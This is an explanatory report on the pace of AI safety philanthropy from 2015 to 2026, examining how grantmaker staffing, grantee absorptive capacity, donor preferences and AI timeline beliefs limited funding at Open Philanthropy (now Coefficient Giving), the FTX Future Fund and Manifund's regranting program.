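# Grantmaker staffing and grantee capacity as limits on the pace of AI safety funding, 2015 to 2026

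## How grants get made and what can slow them

AI safety philanthropy is private giving for work on preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The money pays for technical research on understanding and controlling AI systems, for policy institutes, for fellowships that train newcomers, and for individuals who need a few months' income while they change careers. The forecast scenario *AI 2027* and the MATS research fellowship both rely on it, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from an organization that gives career advice. 80,000 Hours estimates that donors gave about $9 million to the field in 2017, and reports that a single funder gave more than $400 million in 2025. (That funder is also the main source of money for 80,000 Hours, and the guide's author used to work there.)

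The largest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation Good Ventures. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list of funders, puts Coefficient's expected giving for 2026 at about $1 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is next at $250 million, followed by the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy at $200 million and two European foundations, Macroscopic and Astralis, at $100 million each. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, long financed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is listed at $64 million. The list's thirteen entries total about $1.85 billion. Coefficient accounts for a little over half of that, down from around 70 percent on the 2025 figures. Many entries are guesses, and some money is counted twice because one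 funder gives through another, but Coefficient would still rank first even if the figures were far off. A backlog or change of plan at Coefficient therefore affects the total for the whole field.

AI safety funders have often held more money than they gave away. Some people in the field blame a lack of staff to examine grants. Others blame a lack of organizations able to use more money well, or say funders thought powerful AI was far enough off that they could wait to spend. Following one grant through the process helps show where each of these could slow funding.

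### One grant, from first contact to payment

A grantmaker, or grant investigator, finds, examines and recommends grants, usually of someone else's money. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving might, for example, hear of a small American research nonprofit that could use $1 million. Coefficient's *Grantmaking Process* divides the steps from there into five stages, though individual teams vary them.

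The grantmaker starts with a conversation and, if it goes well, writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague. Coefficient Giving calls this stage Strong Interest. A rejection at this stage spares the nonprofit the work of a full investigation. Teams often skip the stage when the applicant has already submitted a proposal through an open call, or when the grant renews an earlier one at a similar size. They also skip it for "discretionary" grants, which certain senior staff can recommend from a small pool without the standard approval. In Coefficient's *Our Grantmaking So Far*, the limit for such grants was 10 percent of a program officer's grantmaking.

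The grantmaker then investigates the grant by reading the plan, checking references, negotiating the budget and writing the recommendation. They ask what could go wrong and how the nonprofit would use grants of different sizes. Applicants have a reason to overstate their record, so grantmakers also talk to people who worked with them and to neutral experts. 80,000 Hours notes that calculation plays a smaller part in AI safety than in some other charitable fields. Grantmakers rely on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the outcomes of similar grants. Coefficient says a typical investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, while complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months. An earlier version of Coefficient's page, from Open Philanthropy, gave a wider range, from a week or less for a small or urgent grant to six to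 nine months or more for a large one.

If the case still looks strong, the grantmaker sends a longer write-up to a manager and senior leadership for conditional approval. This often takes one or two weeks and rarely needs anything more from the applicant. The write-up is important even though this stage is short. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, recalls from two and a half years at Coefficient that a grant can look obvious to someone who has spent months in a sub-field but not to the executive who approves it. Coefficient has since trimmed both stages, and a typical grant now needs active sign-off from one person besides the investigator, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, 2026).

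Formal approval and payment follow. Coefficient generally recommends grants to a partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The partner carries out legal checks, makes the final decision and pays the grant, while Coefficient's grants associates handle the paperwork between the two. More than 99.5 percent of conditionally approved grants have been paid, so the decision is in effect made before this stage. In 2024 the median time from approval to payment was 22 days for individuals and for American nonprofits other than universities, 40 days for foreign nonprofits, 50 for American universities and 76 for foreign universities.

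The whole process takes the imagined nonprofit between two and a little over four months. After payment, the grantmaker usually checks in about every six months. Renewing the grant as it nears its end requires a new investigation, which is sometimes quicker than the first. A funder with many grantees therefore has a good deal of work to do before anyone new applies.

A slow step does not always reduce the number of grants. Seventy-six days of paperwork at a foreign university delays one grant, but the grantmaker can work on something else in the meantime. Slow investigation does reduce the number, because it takes time the same person needs for investigating the next grant. The published durations also leave out the time a proposal waits before anyone opens it. Hazell writes that at Coefficient he regularly saw plausibly good enough proposals wait too long or get rejected, mostly because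 nobody had time to evaluate them properly. He saw the delays firsthand, but he was also urging readers to become grantmakers and was about to join another funder, so he had a case to make.

Applicants lose time as well. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, by the founders of a shared funding database, describes people answering the same questions on slightly different forms for five funders, while outsiders cannot tell whether a project is already funded. Under Open Philanthropy's *Grant investigation policy*, some teams could offer applicants whose investigations did not lead to a grant up to $2,500 for the first two to ten hours of their time, and up to $250 an hour after that.

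Smaller funders can decide much faster, though mostly on much smaller grants. BlueDot Impact, a training organization that began making grants at scale in 2026, decides on grants of up to $20,000 in five days on average, according to Manifund. The Transformative AI Fund, which typically gives $10,000 to $150,000, quotes six to eight weeks. Coefficient promises a decision within three months on its open calls. Some funders avoid much of the process by regranting, or giving chosen individuals a budget to grant on their own judgment.

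### Passive and active grantmaking

Unlike the imagined nonprofit, much of what a funder would like to pay for does not exist yet. Passive grantmaking means judging proposals that applicants send in, often in answer to a request for proposals (RFP), a public call describing the work a funder wants. Active grantmaking means deciding what should exist and then finding or persuading people to build it.

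In passive work, a grantmaker can suggest changes to a proposal as well as accept or reject it, such as a bigger budget in one area and a smaller one in another, or a new hire. The grantmaker can also make the second half of the money depend on milestones. In active work, the grantmaker must first form a view of the field by reading and by talking to researchers, founders and other funders, then write up a missing project and pitch it to possible founders. An existing grantee may be the right organization to run it. While at Coefficient, Hazell suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, start a fellowship in practical policy skills. 80,000 Hours reports that the institute had already considered the idea, and that his advice and the grant tipped the decision.

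Active grantmaking, such as strategy work and headhunting, takes far more staff time per dollar than renewals or incoming proposals, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruiting post by Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient. The claim is plausible even though the post is meant to recruit, because a week spent studying a neglected topic may turn up nothing, and a founder may listen to the pitch and take another job. Hazell adds that about a third of his time went on work that produced no grants directly, such as advising grantees, hiring colleagues and writing strategy memos.

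Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, argues that the passive route requires one applicant both to spot what the field lacks and to be the right person to supply it. People who have a good idea but don't want to run an organization have little reason to apply, and so do capable managers without an idea.

### What sets the yearly total

Ignoring donors' budgets for a moment, a simple identity covers most of what can change a funder's total:

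**yearly giving = number of grantmakers × grants each completes × average grant size, up to the supply of projects above the funding bar**

The funding bar is the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will still make a grant. In global health, Coefficient looks for grants that do at least 2,000 times as much good per dollar as giving the money to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It does not apply that multiplier to AI safety, where the bar depends on judgment and outsiders can't easily tell whether it has changed.

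In a hypothetical example, a funder has 20 grantmakers who each complete 10 grants a year at an average of $1 million, so it gives $200 million a year. If projects above its bar could use $350 million, $150 million of good work goes unfunded. The funder could raise its giving to $300 million by hiring ten more grantmakers, by shortening investigations so that each grantmaker completes 15 grants a year, or by raising the average grant to $1.5 million.

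The three changes have the same calculated effect, but they differ in practice. New staff need recruiting and training, but each grant still gets as much care as before. Shorter investigations take effect immediately but involve less checking. Larger grants need almost no extra labor, provided the recipients can use the money. If the funder makes the first two changes together, its staff could handle $450 million, but the projects that meet its bar can use only $350 million. The funder could spend the remaining $100 million only by lowering its bar and funding projects it had considered too weak.

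The factors also affect one another. Suppose an active grant takes four times as much work as a passive one. If the same 20 people split their time equally between the two, each completes five passive grants and an average of 1.25 active ones, and the funder's total drops from $200 million to $125 million. The team would look less productive judged by that year's spending alone, but the active grants create new organizations, which increase the supply of projects in later years.

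Grant sizes vary so much that the number of grants is a poor guide to how much money a funder gives. By November 1, 2026, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, averaging about $7,200. Manifund counts 232 published Coefficient grants for 2025, worth $409 million and averaging nearly $1.8 million.

Yearly totals also need caution because a commitment is money promised in one year that may be paid out over several. Coefficient's three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot, for example, is a 2025 commitment. Payments can fall far short of promises. The trade publication Inside Philanthropy, whose figures Manifund relays, reported in September 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programs and had disbursed nearly $200 million.

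### How much money a project can use

The ceiling in the identity depends on how quickly extra money becomes less useful. Room for more funding is how much money one organization could use well on top of what it already has. Absorptive capacity is how much more an organization, or a whole field, can spend in a given time before the extra spending falls below the funding bar. A research group might make good use of another $5 million over three years but be unable to hire fast enough to spend it in one.

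An organization's room for more funding has no exact limit. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (2017) distinguishes two ways of modeling it. A returns function gives an organization's impact at every level of funding. A funding gap is a single sum, the difference between the money an organization has and the amount at which it runs out of room. The single sum is convenient, but it doesn't show where the cutoff was set. EA Forum's *Room for more funding* notes that how steeply returns must fall before there is no more room is a matter of definition. If a funder lowers its bar, an organization has more room even if nothing about the organization has changed.

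The amount a grantee requests is a weak measure of how much money it could use well. Open Philanthropy's working assumption was that many grantees keep guessing what they can get and ask for less than they should (*Open Philanthropy: Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant*, reposted by Aaron Gertler in 2020). Small requests may therefore reflect how little grantees expect the funder to give.

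GiveWell, which recommends charities mainly in global health, rolled about $110 million over from 2021 into the next year. Devex's *GiveWell's move to delay $110M reopens debate on giving now vs. later* (2021) explains that GiveWell had already lowered its bar, from at least eight times the value of giving people cash to between five and eight times, and still could not find enough opportunities that met it. Five years later, a contributor to the forum discussion *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell* recalled that many people had assumed GiveWell could place no more than $500 to $600 million that year. By the contributor's account, GiveWell found more opportunities when it came to expect more money, and its expected grantmaking roughly doubled. This is one person's recollection, and health charities can often expand by buying more of a proven product, but it is still a reason to doubt any supposed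 limit on grantmaking that nobody has tried to raise.

### Telling the explanations apart

Timeline beliefs are a funder's estimate of when AI able to transform the world will arrive. They affect the pace of funding by influencing how much the funder budgets to spend now. A funder who expects such AI in thirty years may sensibly save most of the money, while one who expects it in three has little reason to. The table compares this explanation with the others.

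| What limits giving | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | Queues, unspent budgets, and spending that rises with hires while the quality of grants holds | New grantmakers find little worth funding |
| Absorption | Few proposals above the bar, and returns that fall sharply as grants grow | Grantees use large increases well |
| Timeline beliefs | A deliberately low budget, then a jump after a change of mind, without new staff | The funder raises its budget and the money stays unspent |
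| Money, or the donor's preferences | Projects pass review and get nothing; whole topics are off limits | Money lies idle for topics the donor accepts |

Money can run short even in a field with a billion-dollar funder. In mid-2026 grantmaking.ai ran a funding round in which reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications. According to Manifund, the $1 million available funded 33 projects. Donors' preferences can also limit grants, even where money is plentiful. 80,000 Hours points out that Good Ventures stopped funding some of Open Philanthropy's sub-causes despite their long partnership. Hazell says that such restrictions were not a huge issue for him, though he knows others who had far more trouble.

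Most signs, taken alone, fit more than one row of the table. An unspent budget could result from a short-staffed team, a field with few projects worth funding, or a donor who is content to wait. A funding gap at a good organization is also ambiguous. When a reader asked why such gaps persist, Muehlhauser offered several possible reasons. The organization may be trying to diversify its funders. It may be able to use more money well, but not well enough to clear Coefficient's bar. It may have gained room for more funding since its last grant, or it may be waiting in the queue for a renewal. Only the last two reasons concern staffing. A long queue is also hard to interpret, since it may consist of weak proposals and so reveal little about how much good work goes unfunded.

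The explanations can hold at the same time, because a funder's beliefs about timelines affect every other term in the identity. They influence how many people it hires, how early it hires them, and how carefully it vets grants. The shorter the timeline a funder expects, the larger the share of its remaining time an extra month of diligence takes. The donor's temperament also matters. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university center on philanthropy, that she and her colleagues manage uncertainty by investing heavily in expert grantmakers and trusting their judgment. A funder that works this way has in effect chosen to let its giving depend on the supply of such people.

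A change of beliefs can make a staff shortage worse. Muehlhauser writes that as Coefficient's timelines shortened, his team put more effort into creating new organizations, the most labor-intensive kind of grantmaking, and closed an RFP to free staff for it. A funder's staffing also affects how much money grantees can absorb later. Organizations need time to hire and plan, which is one reason Coefficient Giving gives for spending more now, before an expected wave of new donors. A funder with too few people to start new projects in one year may find too few projects above its bar two years later, when the cause is hard to see.

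In the same September 2026 post, the head of Coefficient's AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking writes that her timelines have shortened and that staff time is the main limit on the team's impact. A rise in spending under those conditions fits the first and third rows of the table equally well, unless one can establish whether the larger budget came before or after the people and faster procedures to spend it.

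## 2015 to 2020: few organizations to fund and few people to judge them

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, and at first it relied on others to judge proposals. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, had requested proposals on keeping AI systems robust and beneficial. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000, according to its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), and a panel of experts chose the winners. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy and later its chief executive, wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the organization would not have taken part if its own nontechnical staff had needed to choose them.

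Karnofsky knew of only a few other organizations that focused on reducing risks from advanced AI, among them the Future of Humanity Institute, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked. Most had ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with money and careers, and few of their staff had much experience in mainstream machine learning. He thought some of the organizations had substantial room for more funding. Elon Musk had paid for most of the Future of Life Institute's program but had since turned to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale.

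At the start of 2015, only six people spent more than half their time on Open Philanthropy, and they covered every cause from criminal justice to pandemics. The team roughly doubled over the year, as Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*. For 2016 he assigned one person, Daniel Dewey, to AI full-time, while he and Nick Beckstead gave it a large part of their time. Dewey had worked at both the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute, so the only full-time AI grantmaker came from the small community he would be funding. Karnofsky listed the risk of an echo chamber among his reservations about the program.

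### Little time and few grants ready to make

In a 2016 essay, Karnofsky called Open Philanthropy "short on capacity relative to funding" and considered senior staff time scarcer than money. By default he preferred causes with plenty of "shovel-ready" grants, which staff could investigate and recommend fairly quickly. AI safety had few, but he prioritized it anyway, hoping that devoting a lot of senior staff time to it in 2016 would lead to better grants later. Hiring more people would not easily have solved the shortage, because recent hires still needed supervision and Karnofsky thought management was the bottleneck.

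These remarks deserve some trust because Open Philanthropy was about to slow its hiring, whereas much of the later evidence for a shortage of grantmakers comes from funders who were recruiting.

However, they mix a shortage of staff with a shortage of projects. AI safety took so much time because the field barely existed. The team had to decide which technical problems were worth funding and then find people to work on them. It approached 35 machine learning researchers it did not know well and had spoken to 25 by the time of the essay. Karnofsky also had reasons to go slowly. He worried that clumsy grants could feed alarmist press coverage, lead to premature regulation or turn leading researchers against the subject, and he wanted wide advice before any major grant.

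In its first full year of AI grantmaking, Open Philanthropy recommended about $11 million in grants, according to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*. About half of that, $5.56 million, went to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley. The Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms got $2.4 million and the Future of Humanity Institute about $2 million. Some grants were much smaller, such as the $32,000 given to AI Impacts, a group that studies strategic questions about advanced AI (Open Philanthropy, *AI Impacts — General Support (2016)*, 2017).

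Open Philanthropy's biosecurity program recommended a bit over $21 million in 2016, nearly twice the AI total, even though its program officer, Jaime Yassif, only started in the middle of that year. Most of the money, $16 million, went to the Center for Health Security, an established institution. AI safety had a full-time program officer for the whole year and a good deal of senior attention, but its largest grant went to a center that did not exist yet. Two programs in one year are weak evidence, but the comparison suggests that a shortage of organizations limited AI safety funding more than a shortage of staff did.

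Even an existing organization might not qualify for a large grant. Open Philanthropy gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, $500,000 in 2016 despite serious reservations that a second grantmaker would not have removed. Technical advisers thought MIRI's main research agenda had less potential to reduce risk than other directions, according to an abstract of *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2016)* (2016).

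AI recommendations then jumped to about $40 million in 2017, but $30 million of that was a single grant to OpenAI, as Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*. The remaining $10 million or so was close to the previous year's total and included $6.5 million for technical research at MIRI, Berkeley and Stanford. The OpenAI grant shows how quickly the total could rise once a funder found an organization able to take a large sum, but it isn't evidence that the rest of the field could have taken similar sums.

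These figures are hard to reconcile with 80,000 Hours' estimate that all donors together gave around $9 million in 2017, because Open Philanthropy alone recommended more than that even without OpenAI. Payments spread over several years may explain part of the gap, and the two sources may also define AI safety differently. Either way, the sums were small for a funder that was recommending well over $100 million a year across its main causes.

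### A decision to hold giving level

Open Philanthropy may also have kept its spending low on purpose, and its annual reviews contain a good deal of evidence for this. Across all causes, the grants it recommended rose from under $20 million in 2015 to over $100 million in 2016 while it hired few people, though part of the increase was probably a delayed result of doubling the team the year before. Karnofsky then wrote that the organization could "fairly easily" raise its giving further if it made that a goal. It planned instead to keep staff and grants at roughly the same level in 2017 while it worked out how to divide money among causes and when to save it for later.

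That is hard to reconcile with a shortage of grantmakers limiting Open Philanthropy's overall giving. It is weaker evidence about AI safety, because the organization could perhaps have raised its total by giving more to causes with large, established charities while its AI team still struggled to find anything to fund.

A year later, Karnofsky expected that it could be several years or more before Open Philanthropy tried to increase its annual giving much. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, he wrote that the organization had decided "to err on the side of holding more money in reserve" while it sought more confidence in its priorities, and that it expected to avoid major growth in total giving for the time being.

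Open Philanthropy deliberately held back money that it could have spent on expanding "near-termist" causes, which help people and animals alive today. It hoped to spend some of this reserve on "long-termist" work, which aims to improve the long-run future and includes AI safety, once there was more to fund. Karnofsky tentatively expected long-termist work to receive large allocations eventually, but found it generally less ready for funding, which was one reason Open Philanthropy waited.

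Open Philanthropy's hiring also suggests that it did not see a lack of grantmakers as its main problem. It spent most of 2018 on a recruiting drive that ended with five new full-time research staff. They were hired mainly to examine beliefs behind the organization's choice of causes, such as the view that AI had a nontrivial chance of transforming the world by 2036, and Karnofsky did not present them as a way to make more grants. By the time of Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, the organization had over 40 people, up from perhaps a dozen four years earlier. Hiring was again a low priority, and the plan for 2020 was still to keep giving at the current level. Some of the new staff did operations work that Open Philanthropy had once shared with GiveWell, so the number of grantmakers grew by less than the total staff.

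Open Philanthropy did hire people to reduce a different delay, the months it often took in 2016 to finalize and announce a grant after staff had recommended it. The new hires handled the paperwork, and the average time to payment halved in 2017. In 2019, Open Philanthropy handled 311 grants, with a median of 13 days between recommendation and payment. Its target for yearly giving did not change.

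Beliefs about AI timelines made waiting to spend easier to defend. In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more, but thought it could plausibly be more than a century away. He considered 20 years urgent by a philanthropist's standards because new fields and institutions grow slowly. This is a much stronger reason to start building a field early than to spend most of the money early, especially for a funder that expects to find better grants once the field has grown.

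In 2016, Karnofsky also argued for moving quickly on the best causes, partly because he expected more philanthropists to adopt similar approaches in later years. An early grant was therefore more likely to fund something that would not otherwise happen. This argument was especially strong for AI safety, since few other large donors were interested.

Open Philanthropy had not settled the question of timing by the end of the decade. In 2019, its AI timelines researchers had three unfinished reports on whether transformative AI was reasonably likely within a couple of decades. Karnofsky wrote that the work had been much harder than expected and was difficult to hire for. In 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended over $200 million in grants across all causes, according to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*. By then it was asking how quickly to increase its giving and had built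 a model to optimize spending over time, but the model covered only near-termist causes.

### The student project that became MATS

In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that a lack of talent and a lack of strategic clarity held the organization's AI work back at first. By talent he seems to have meant people in the field more than grantmakers, since he went on to describe funding for training programs and young research centers. Extra staff can get through proposals faster, but without strategic clarity they don't help much, because nobody knows what a good proposal would look like.

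Berger's account agrees with Karnofsky's essay about the state of the field but leaves out the decision to keep money in reserve. A year earlier, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) had described Open Philanthropy's first decade as groundwork, spent learning and building a team so that Good Ventures could eventually give at the rate needed to spend its founders' fortune within their lifetimes. That fits a planned slow start. Berger wrote both accounts as a chief executive looking back on his own organization's choices, so the reviews written at the time are better evidence of what it intended.

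The program explicitly aimed to grow the field. Dewey admitted in *Potential risks from advanced AI* that field growth might be the wrong strategy, but it at least gave the team something to track.

The program that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), the best-known success, began as a side project. Some students affiliated with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative wanted a summer program to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. By Berger's account, Open Philanthropy made a first grant of $250,000 to the program in 2019. The first cohort had five fellows, and the program had no permanent full-time staff. Later cohorts grew to around 100.

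The grant to OpenAI was 120 times the size of the Stanford grant. The Stanford grant was probably a poor use of a grantmaker's time if judged by money moved per hour. But the field was short of trained people and needed programs like this one before it could absorb larger sums. Graduates could go on to staff or found organizations that later grants would support.

One success chosen in hindsight is weak evidence about small grants in general. Berger was arguing for the value of early bets, and he didn't say how many similar grants failed. He also disclosed that his wife had joined the MATS staff. Some of the fellows might have entered the field anyway. Still, the case suggests how a staff shortage could have mattered even when there was little to fund. If Open Philanthropy had employed more people to look for student projects in 2019, it might have found a few more worth $250,000.

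### The 2019 argument over vetting

Whether funders were missing such projects became a public argument in March 2019. In *EA is vetting-constrained*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous EA person (2019) pointed out that the movement had billions of dollars and many talented people who could not find jobs in it. The writer estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organizations could use both, and claimed to know at least five of the founders personally. If so, the obstacle was something other than a shortage of money, people or projects.

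The post suggested that funders might think the new organizations were not good enough, or might have too few staff to find out. A cautious funder with too few staff would turn down an unfamiliar project or give the money to an established group instead. The writer suspected both explanations played a part but leaned toward staffing, because it was unlikely that every established organization was a better use of the next dollar than every new one.

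The evidence was mostly anecdotal. One startup reached the interview stage before learning that the funder lacked the expertise to judge its work and relied heavily on references. Another approached at least four funders, three of which deferred to the fourth. The fourth promised a decision in November, postponed it to December and then until after the holidays, and at one point admitted that it lacked the capacity to review the application properly. The post also cited an August 2018 round in which EA Funds, a group of pooled charitable funds, gave the money to safe, established recipients. A commenter replied that the two rounds since then had included newer projects.

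These stories show that some applicants dealt with overstretched funders, but not that the applicants deserved money. The writer also had a stake in that question, having chosen a pseudonym to protect projects that might need grants from the same funders.

The sums were also small. Another commenter in the *EA is vetting-constrained* discussion thought $100,000 was enough to start an organization and run it for a year. At that rate, all 20 hypothetical organizations would have needed $2 million. Open Philanthropy was recommending over $100 million a year and holding back far more. Vetting all 20 faster would have barely reduced the unspent money, though it might have mattered a great deal for the future of the field.

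A grantmaker with experience at Open Philanthropy replied that vetting was close to the problem but not quite it. The grantmaker said the easy grants had already been made, and the rest took more work because the case was confusing, the team was inexperienced, or the plan needed reshaping to serve the funder's goals. Sometimes the applicant had only a vague idea and needed help finding colleagues. On this account, funders needed grantmakers who could act as mentors, and adding people who only sorted applications faster would achieve little. The grantmaker also suspected that lowering the bar would be bad for the world but could not easily explain why, so readers could not assess the most important part of the high-standards explanation.

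The manager of the EA Meta Fund, which supported projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement, reported after its first open application round that the fund had received far fewer applications than expected and had time to spare. It funded roughly a quarter of them. About half were clearly below the bar, and further investigation of the remaining quarter tended to confirm the manager's first doubts. A year later, the fund was still getting only about 12 applications per round.

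This is the most direct test in the discussion, and it is evidence against a shortage of vetting, at least for that fund. It is limited as evidence about AI safety because the manager thought other areas might differ, and because an application round only reaches people who already have a project and know where to apply. The manager concluded that the fund needed to do more mentoring and outreach, which also takes staff time.

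Another respondent argued that hiring more staff at the funders would help less than one might think, because judging an ambitious AI safety project often meant consulting senior researchers, who were few and busy. A skeptic answered that venture capitalists are seldom leading experts in the fields they back and rely heavily on the strength of the founding team. That argument may hold for a training program, but it is less convincing for research whose value even specialists dispute, as Open Philanthropy's experience with MIRI had shown.

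The two explanations in the original post were also connected. One commenter observed that the vetting a funder needs depends on its standards, ranging from none if it has no standards to more than it could ever do if they are impossibly high. The number of grantmakers it needs therefore depends on how high its standards are and how sure it wants to be that a project meets them. The commenter thought the standards were too high and that fear for the movement's reputation was holding back new ideas.

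Around that time, Open Philanthropy changed how it set grants for its largest effective altruism grantees. According to a passage quoted in the discussion, this was partly because it felt it was providing less oversight and vetting than it would ideally like, and that other donors sometimes assumed it had looked more deeply than it had. This is better evidence of thin staffing than a founder's complaint about a slow reply, because the funder was admitting a weakness in its own work. Open Philanthropy still made the grants, so the shortage reduced the amount of checking but had no clear effect on the amount of money.

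Later discussion focused more on grantees. In 2020 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours named organizational capacity, infrastructure and management among the movement's main bottlenecks, according to an EA Forum wiki entry. A group with too few managers may be unable to use a larger grant, even if a funder has vetted the group carefully.

A 2021 follow-up to the 2019 post reported many more new initiatives and even more unspent money. The EA Meta Fund had recently rejected one of the author's applications without giving a reason. The follow-up proposed training more grantmakers and letting each of them make small exploratory grants alone. Grantmakers would talk to every grantee regularly and stop funding those they lost confidence in. The idea was modeled on a supporter of one of the author's earlier projects, who had called for about an hour a month and eventually withdrew the money, which helped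 the author decide to quit. Such a scheme makes it quicker to approve a grant to a stranger, but it still needs staff, because a grantmaker with 30 grantees would spend about 30 hours a month on the calls alone.

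## 2022 onward: regranting as a way around scarce staff

Regranting soon gave the 2021 proposal to let individual grantmakers make small grants alone a much larger trial than its author had in mind. Regrantors, who receive budgets to give away, mostly keep their ordinary jobs. According to Manifund (2025), the funding platform that also publishes the list of funders, good AI safety program officers are hard to find because anyone who knows the field well enough could be doing the research instead. A researcher who won't leave a lab to become a grantmaker may still agree to spend a few hours a month giving money away.

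### How a regrant is made

Manifund looks for regrantors with good taste in projects, time to search for them, and contacts in a place or subject that its other regrantors don't cover. It mostly avoids existing grantmakers and people who can easily recommend grants to a philanthropist, since they could often get the same projects funded anyway. It made an exception for Aidan O'Gara, a grantmaker at Longview Philanthropy, partly because Longview rarely considered grants under $200,000. The first ten regrantors Manifund announced for 2025 included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and Joel Becker of METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Each regrantor gets a budget of $100,000 or more.

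The regrantor then looks for projects, often among people they already know. Manifund hopes regrantors will spend at least five hours a month talking to grantees and writing up grants. It asks them to favor projects that larger funders haven't noticed and that need money soon, typically $5,000 to $50,000. An organization that has already raised $1 million probably has a public record and someone to raise money for it, so a regrantor adds little by finding it.

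The funder then checks the recommendation, mainly for potential harm. The FTX Future Fund, which ran the largest trial of regranting, screened each recommendation for possible downsides, conflicts of interest and effects on the community (Future Fund, 2022). It typically approved a grant within 72 hours. Manifund can get money into a grantee's bank account less than a week after the recommendation. Coefficient's investigations take far longer because its staff must also decide whether the project is good enough, which regranting leaves largely to one person.

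Funders have handled conflicts of interest differently. Manifund publishes each grant with the regrantor's name and, often, their reasons. Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a public record of the program, shows that some regrantors disclose ties when they give. When Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong, she mentioned that her employer had been working on new projects with Lightcone. The Future Fund did not publish a list of its regrantors. Readers of its update debated the policy, and one argued that a public list would invite people to tailor projects to a particular regrantor's tastes. Another said a former grantmaker had quit partly because of flattery, but conceded that secrecy made favoritism harder to detect.

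The Future Fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants. Part of the pay depended on whether the fund later backed the projects they had started, which gave them a reason to care about quality, although paying for volume also rewarded them for spending. Regrantors who did well could get more money to give. Manifund similarly tops up the budgets of regrantors whose grants it finds exciting.

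### The Future Fund's trial

The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. AI was one of its roughly ten areas of interest. Nick Beckstead, who had helped Karnofsky build Open Philanthropy's AI program, ran the fund. His team was very small, and only five people signed its resignation letter that November.

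The fund piloted regranting with 20 people in late February and expanded in early April to more than 100 regrantors, who had budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. More than 50 others could recommend grants through a simplified form but had no budget of their own. The fund set aside over $100 million for the two groups to use in a six-month trial. It also ran an open call for applications, and its staff made grants directly. By mid-June the three routes had produced 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

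| Route | Grants | Total | Average | The fund's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 | The route it was most excited about |
| Open call | 69 | $26–27 million | about $380,000 | Fine, but slow and distracting |
| Staff-led grants | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million | A good return on time, but hard to scale up |

Staff-led grants accounted for more than half of the money, largely because they were so large. The largest, $15 million, went to Longview for its own grantmaking, and about $14 million went to the Centre for Effective Altruism. The fund had expected the best of these projects to get most of their money from other funders if it didn't support them.

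Regrantors made 60 of the fund's 76 AI grants and directed $11 million of the roughly $20 million it gave to AI. Staff made one AI grant of their own. The largest regrant was $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building a research assistant on language models. Another provided up to $490,000 for a nine-week summer course in machine learning safety for as many as 100 students. More than 20 university students got between $3,000 and $20,000 for summer research and study, mostly on AI safety.

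According to the Future Fund, most regrants went to projects it would not otherwise have known about, and these projects seemed about as good as those it found by other means. It estimated that about 80 percent of the money went to grants it would probably have made without deferring to the regrantor. This eases concerns about waste and suggests that regrantors contributed mainly by finding projects, more than by seeing merit that staff would have missed. The people who designed the program made this estimate only months after the first grants.

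Speed clearly mattered in at least one case. A regrantor had read a Berkeley law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to support him in full-time biosecurity work. The student soon had to answer a law firm's job offer. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and he took the grant.

By June, more than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while a few very active ones had spent their whole budgets and received more. About 40 percent of the way through the trial, regrantors as a group had used less than a third of the money set aside. Having a budget evidently doesn't guarantee that a regrantor will have the time or the leads to spend it. Regrantors made 110 grants under $50,000, worth about $2 million in total, while the 11 largest grants totaled $23 million.

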